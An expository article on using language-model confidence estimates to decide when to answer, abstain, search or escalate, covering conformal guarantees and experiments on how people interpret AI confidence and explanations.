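Software can use a model's confidence to decide whether to give an answer, withhold it, search for documents or pass the question on. This has reduced errors in experiments, although it is not always clear how much of the improvement came from the confidence estimates. People who read a model's answers have benefited less, because they often judge its confidence by the wrong cues.

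### When to answer

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer's chance of being right is p, the expected score for giving it is:

p − (1 − p)c

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses c points and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its probability of being right, p, is greater than c/(1 + c). If an error loses 2 points, that threshold is two-thirds. Kalai and colleagues (2025) proposed confidence targets that use the same rule in reverse, with the penalty calculated from a chosen threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, the model should answer only when its chance of being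 right is above 75%, which is also the threshold when an error loses 3 points and abstaining earns nothing.

Models A, B and C from the scoring examples each get six of ten questions right. The table shows what each would score by following the rule, under four penalties for an error.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Answering everything | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
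| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −14 | −7 | 0 | 0 |

When an error loses 2 points, Model A answers the five questions on which it states 90% and gets three right and two wrong, for a score of 3 − 4 = −1. Model B states 60% every time, so it abstains and scores 0. Model C answers the five questions on which it states 80% and gets four right, for a score of 4 − 2 = 2.

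Model A loses points because the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Calibrating its confidence to 60% would make it abstain throughout, like Model B, and raise its score to 0. To score above 0, a model also needs discrimination, because it has to identify a group of answers that are right often enough to gain points on average.

Discrimination without calibration can fail too. Fleming and Lau's imaginary quiz-taker states 90% for every correct answer and 80% for every error. She would answer all ten questions, because both numbers are above two-thirds, and score −2. A threshold of 85% would give her 6 points, but someone would have to check her past results to find that threshold.

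The value of confidence also depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of half a point, all three models should answer every question, so their confidence makes no difference. With a penalty of 5 points, even Model C's better answers are not reliable enough to give.

### Gains from abstaining

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of abstention on SimpleQA, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, because some of the withheld answers were right.

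Whether it is worth losing some right answers to remove errors depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose the method removes 15 errors and five right answers from every 100 questions. Accuracy over all 100 questions falls by five percentage points, but if a right answer earns one point, the total score rises when each error loses more than a third of a point. Like sampling agreement, the method misses errors that the model repeats.

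The same conflict affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every SimpleQA question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. Yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains more and makes far fewer errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 2, o4-mini would score below −125 per 100 questions, while a model that never answered would score 0.

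### Signalling uncertainty within the response

A confidence stated after the answer comes too late to change the reasoning that produced it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, therefore trained two kinds of signal. One is an ordinary confidence at the end of the response. The other is a marker that the model writes during its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact, which gives the software a chance to intervene before the model reaches an answer. (This is a different group from Guo and colleagues who studied image networks in 2017.)

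The reward for the final confidence is equivalent to RLCR's, which subtracts the squared error of the confidence. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with that accuracy would have a Brier score of about 0.230 if it always stated 35.8% confidence, so the trained model's confidence also tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

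Training for the marker used four rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

Writing the marker lowers the reward by 1.5 points if the answer is right and raises it by 2 points if the answer is wrong. It therefore raises the expected reward when p, the chance of being right, is below 4/7, or about 57%, because 2(1 − p) is then greater than 1.5p. A developer who wanted more warnings could raise this threshold by increasing the penalty for unmarked errors.

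After training, the first marker appeared at points throughout the response, not just near the end. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this probably had little to do with uncertainty. Grading used the final answer line, and the share of responses with that line rose from 59% to almost 100%. Before training, about 30% of responses with that line were right, so learning to finish in the required format could explain the whole gain in accuracy.

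The full system adds a probe that uses the activations around the first marker to determine whether to act. In a development test, the system flagged 576 of the trained model's 653 wrong answers (88%). The equivalent system with the untrained model flagged 128 of 848 wrong answers (15%).

Flags like these could also be used to decide when a model should abstain. The untrained model got 27.4% of the test questions right. A probe of its activations, with no marker, flagged 69.9% of the questions, and the model was right on 65.3% of the others. If a correct answer scores 1 point, an error loses 2 and an abstention scores 0, answering everything would score about −118 per 100 questions, while answering only the unflagged ones would score about −1. Never answering would be slightly better still, because 65.3% is just below the two-thirds accuracy needed to break even.

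With the trained marker, the system left 40.8% of questions unflagged, and Guo and colleagues report 71.9% accuracy on them. At that accuracy, the system would score about 6 points per 100 questions. Their other figures for the same test imply about 85% accuracy, which would give a score of about 22. Either score is better than abstaining on every question, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

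### Looking things up

Retrieval gives the model documents to read before it answers. Searching for every question is slower and can make answers worse, because irrelevant documents may mislead the model on questions it would have answered correctly. Guo and colleagues tested whether the two trained signals could be used to decide when to search, using 500 questions from each of five sets. The model first answered without documents, and if its signal indicated doubt, it searched once and answered again.

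The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, for all five question sets combined and for one of them, Natural Questions. DRAGIN is an earlier method that decides, while the model is writing, when to search.

| Method | Searches, all questions | Right, all questions | Right, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 25.9% | 29.2% |
| Always search | 100% | 28.4% | 25.4% |
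| DRAGIN | 76.8% | 32.7% | 23.8% |
| Stated confidence, untrained model | 13.1% | 21.8% | 17.8% |
| Stated confidence, trained model | 48.1% | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Marker, trained model | 61.4% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Searching for every question raised accuracy on the three question sets that require combining several facts, but lowered it on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, where it fell from 54.8% to 43.0%. Searching selectively could therefore improve accuracy. The trained models did best overall, and the one that used stated confidence searched for fewer than half the questions. The untrained model's stated confidence rarely triggered a search, and accuracy was lower than with no searching.

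Guo and colleagues attribute the gains to better control signals, but on Natural Questions this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The model trained to state its confidence searched for 25.0% of the questions and was 23.2 points more accurate than the untrained model without documents. If training had changed only when the model searched, the searches would have had to turn wrong answers into right ones for at least 93% of those questions. Searching every time gave only 25.4% right answers, so the trained model was probably also better at answering or at using the documents. The comparison doesn't include runs of the trained model with a search for every question or with searches at random, which would show how much the confidence contributed.

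### Passing a question on

A system can also send doubtful questions to a stronger model or a person. Suppose the second opinion is right with probability a and costs k points to obtain. Keeping the first answer has an expected score of p(1 + c) − c, and passing the question on has an expected score of a(1 + c) − c − k. Passing it on is better when:

p < a − k/(1 + c)

If an error loses 2 points, the stronger model is right 90% of the time, and using it deducts 0.3 points, the system should send the stronger model any question where its own confidence is below 80%. Without a stronger model, it would also answer the questions where its confidence is between 67% and 80%.

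But the stronger model's accuracy, a, has to be measured on the questions that the system passes on, which are likely to be hard for that model too. If it gets only 60% of them right, passing one on has an expected score of 1.8 − 2 − 0.3 = −0.5, so abstaining would be better.

Human reviewers may also do no better than the model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people without specialist knowledge answered exam questions after reading a model's answer and explanation. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Review by these participants would have added errors, however well the system had chosen which answers to send them.

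### Guarantees from conformal methods

The rules above need calibrated confidence. Conformal methods instead set a threshold from a sample of marked questions, and their guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. For a multiple-choice test, the procedure could be:

1. The evaluator takes 99 marked questions and records the probability that the model gave to the right option in each.
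2. The evaluator sorts these 99 probabilities and finds the tenth lowest. Suppose it is 0.12.
3. For a new question, the system lists every option with a probability of at least 0.12.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 marked ones, the list will contain the right option at least 90% of the time. When the probability of the new question's right option is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The system leaves the right option out only if its probability is among the ten lowest, which happens at most 10% of the time. In general, for an error rate of α and n marked questions, the evaluator uses the value in place α(n + 1), rounded down, counting from the lowest.

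The length of the list then indicates how uncertain the model is. A system might act on a list with one option and send longer lists to a person. However, the 90% is an average over all lists, and the short ones may be right less often. Suppose half the lists contain every option, and so always include the right one, while the other half contain a single option that is right 80% of the time. The overall rate is 90%, but one in five of the answers that the system acts on is wrong.

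The same reasoning can set a threshold for abstaining, such as the tenth-highest confidence among 99 of the model's wrong answers. If the model answers only when its confidence is above that threshold, it will on average give no more than 10% of the wrong answers it would otherwise give in the future.

This guarantee does not limit the error rate among the answers the model gives, which also depends on how many right answers pass the threshold. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and four of its 40 wrong answers pass. If 30 right answers also pass, about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. If its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, right answers pass at the same 10% rate as wrong ones, so only six pass and 40% of the answers it gives are wrong.

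Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the marked and new questions is equally likely. This holds when both are random samples from the same stream of questions, but not when a public benchmark is used to set a threshold for a hospital's questions. The guarantee is also an average over all the subjects together, so it can hold for a mixture of geography and sport while failing for sport. It also averages over the samples that the evaluator might have drawn. With 99 marked questions, the actual error rate for a particular sample could easily be 7% or 13% instead of 10%.

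### When the questions change

A confidence threshold can become wrong after an operator sets it if users start asking about other subjects or the developer updates the model.

Suppose first that Model C receives more easy questions, but its answers at 80% confidence are still right 80% of the time and those at 40% are still right 40% of the time. If an error loses 2 points, two-thirds is still the best threshold for answering. But a guarantee about the share of all questions answered wrongly may fail. When half the questions get 80% confidence, Model C answers 10% of all questions wrongly. When 90% get 80% confidence, the share rises to 18% because the model answers more questions.

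Now suppose the new questions are misleading, and Model C's answers at 80% are right only 60% of the time. On five such answers, it would average three right and two wrong, for a score of −1, so using the same threshold would now lose points instead of earning them. The model still writes "80%", so users can't detect the problem from its output. Similarly, training improved GPT-4.1-mini's calibration on some subjects but worsened it on another.

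An operator can detect such a change by checking a random sample of the system's answers. If Model C's answers at 80% are still right 80% of the time, a sample of 50 of them will contain fewer than 34 right answers only about 1% of the time. If their accuracy has fallen to 60%, this will happen about 84% of the time. The sample has to include confident answers, because staff who check only the doubtful ones would never see the errors that the threshold lets through.

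### What people learn from a model's explanation

Chatbots usually don't show users a probability, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this, in the same 2024 study that produced the results on changed answers. They used exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 (an earlier Google model) and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that it was correct.

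| Questions and model | AUROC, model's token probability | AUROC, people |
|---|---|---|
| Exam, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| Exam, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in their token probabilities. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. These questions covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so they included more low-confidence answers than an ordinary sample would. People might overestimate accuracy less on a typical mix of questions.

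In a second set of experiments, explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave higher estimates of the chance that an answer was right when the phrase expressed more confidence. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

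The experiment had paired phrases with questions regardless of the model's confidence. To simulate a system whose wording matches its token probability, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the two happened to agree. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the original explanations. A model can therefore convey useful doubt in ordinary words, provided the words depend on an informative signal.

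The participants learned which of the model's answers to doubt, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They had to choose an option, so they could not abstain as the threshold rule allows, and they mostly knew too little to improve on the model's choice. The same information is more useful to a person who can look something up or ask an expert.

### The confidence people attribute to AI

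People also form an impression of a system's confidence when it states none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern. The same formulas generated the choices and response times for both, so their performance was equivalent. Participants rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100, giving the robot an average of 54.2 and the person 45.7.

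The difference remained when the researchers replaced the robot with an unseen "computer algorithm" (56.8 against 48.0). It was smaller when the task was to choose which of two countries had more people (63.2 against 59.1). In another experiment, participants could change their choice after receiving advice, and they switched more often when they believed the advice came from an algorithm. There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

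The last experiment was designed to find the cause. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. Both then got 65% right, but participants still rated the first as more confident, at 58.9 against 55.1. Beliefs about a system's ability can therefore change how confident it seems. In the first experiment, the robot's advantage shrank as participants saw more of its choices, but did not disappear.

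These agents were not chatbots, and most of the tasks involved judging images. Still, the results suggest that if a chatbot leaves out its confidence, users will not necessarily treat it as unsure, and may assume it is more confident than a person with the same record. Participants also took faster responses to be more confident, which could mislead them if a system's speed depends mainly on its hardware.

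### Confidence labels and first impressions

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to display a chatbot's confidence. Each of the 5,151 participants, all adults in the United States, saw one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no confidence indicator. Others showed a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, or sources with wording that expressed high or low confidence.

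Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some form of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The averages were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The displayed confidence therefore had about the same small effect on people's judgement as whether the answer was right.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. We should expect this of sensible participants, because confidence is evidence about an answer only until they know whether it is right. Labels may still matter in everyday use, where nobody tells people whether the answer is right and they may act on their first impression.

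The experiment also can't show whether a good indicator would help, because it paired both high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the label carried no information about whether an answer was right. Testing whether an indicator helps would require a label that is usually right, many questions per person and a decision for participants to make.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A confidence percentage could therefore be perfectly calibrated as a probability and still mislead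 someone who takes "85%" to mean that the answer needs no further checking.

Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but participants in the experiment initially trusted the percentages less than the "high" and "low" labels. In a separate survey of 1,000 people, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to check an answer, behind looking for information elsewhere and reading the chatbot's sources.

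Other experiments found that displayed confidence affects people's decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 work on explanations of AI advice, participants were more confident in their own decisions when the system displayed high certainty. They were also more confident when its advice was correct, but this explained only about a quarter as much of the variation in their confidence.

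Too little confidence also causes errors. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that low-confidence and miscalibrated recommendations led users to reject even accurate advice. This complicates Warren and colleagues' suggestion that cautious indicators may be preferable because users lose more trust after a confident error. Caution makes sense for a drug dose, where following wrong advice is probably worse than ignoring right advice. Following wrong advice may not be worse when choosing a film, and an indicator that always understates confidence would make people discard good answers for little benefit.

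### Learning when to rely on a model

People can also become less willing to abstain when they see a model's answer. A press article by Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, describes a study by researchers at three French and Italian universities. When AI advice was available, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%. People's accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for correct answers barely helped.

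If the accuracy figures cover all the questions, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. With a penalty of 2 points per error, the average score per 100 questions would fall from −31 to −167. The AI's answers must often have been wrong for accuracy to fall so far, so the study shows the effect of bad advice, not the average effect of AI advice. But in this case, having an answer available removed the doubt that would have kept people from giving a wrong one.

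Feedback seems to help people adjust how much they rely on an AI assistant. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback after each conversation, and their reliance on helpful and unhelpful assistants diverged as the feedback accumulated. In the second experiment, which used the same materials without feedback, reliance showed no systematic change over repeated conversations, even though participants' ratings suggested they were somewhat aware of the difference between the assistants. In both experiments, the assistant was less likely to change the minds of participants who were initially more confident in their own answers.
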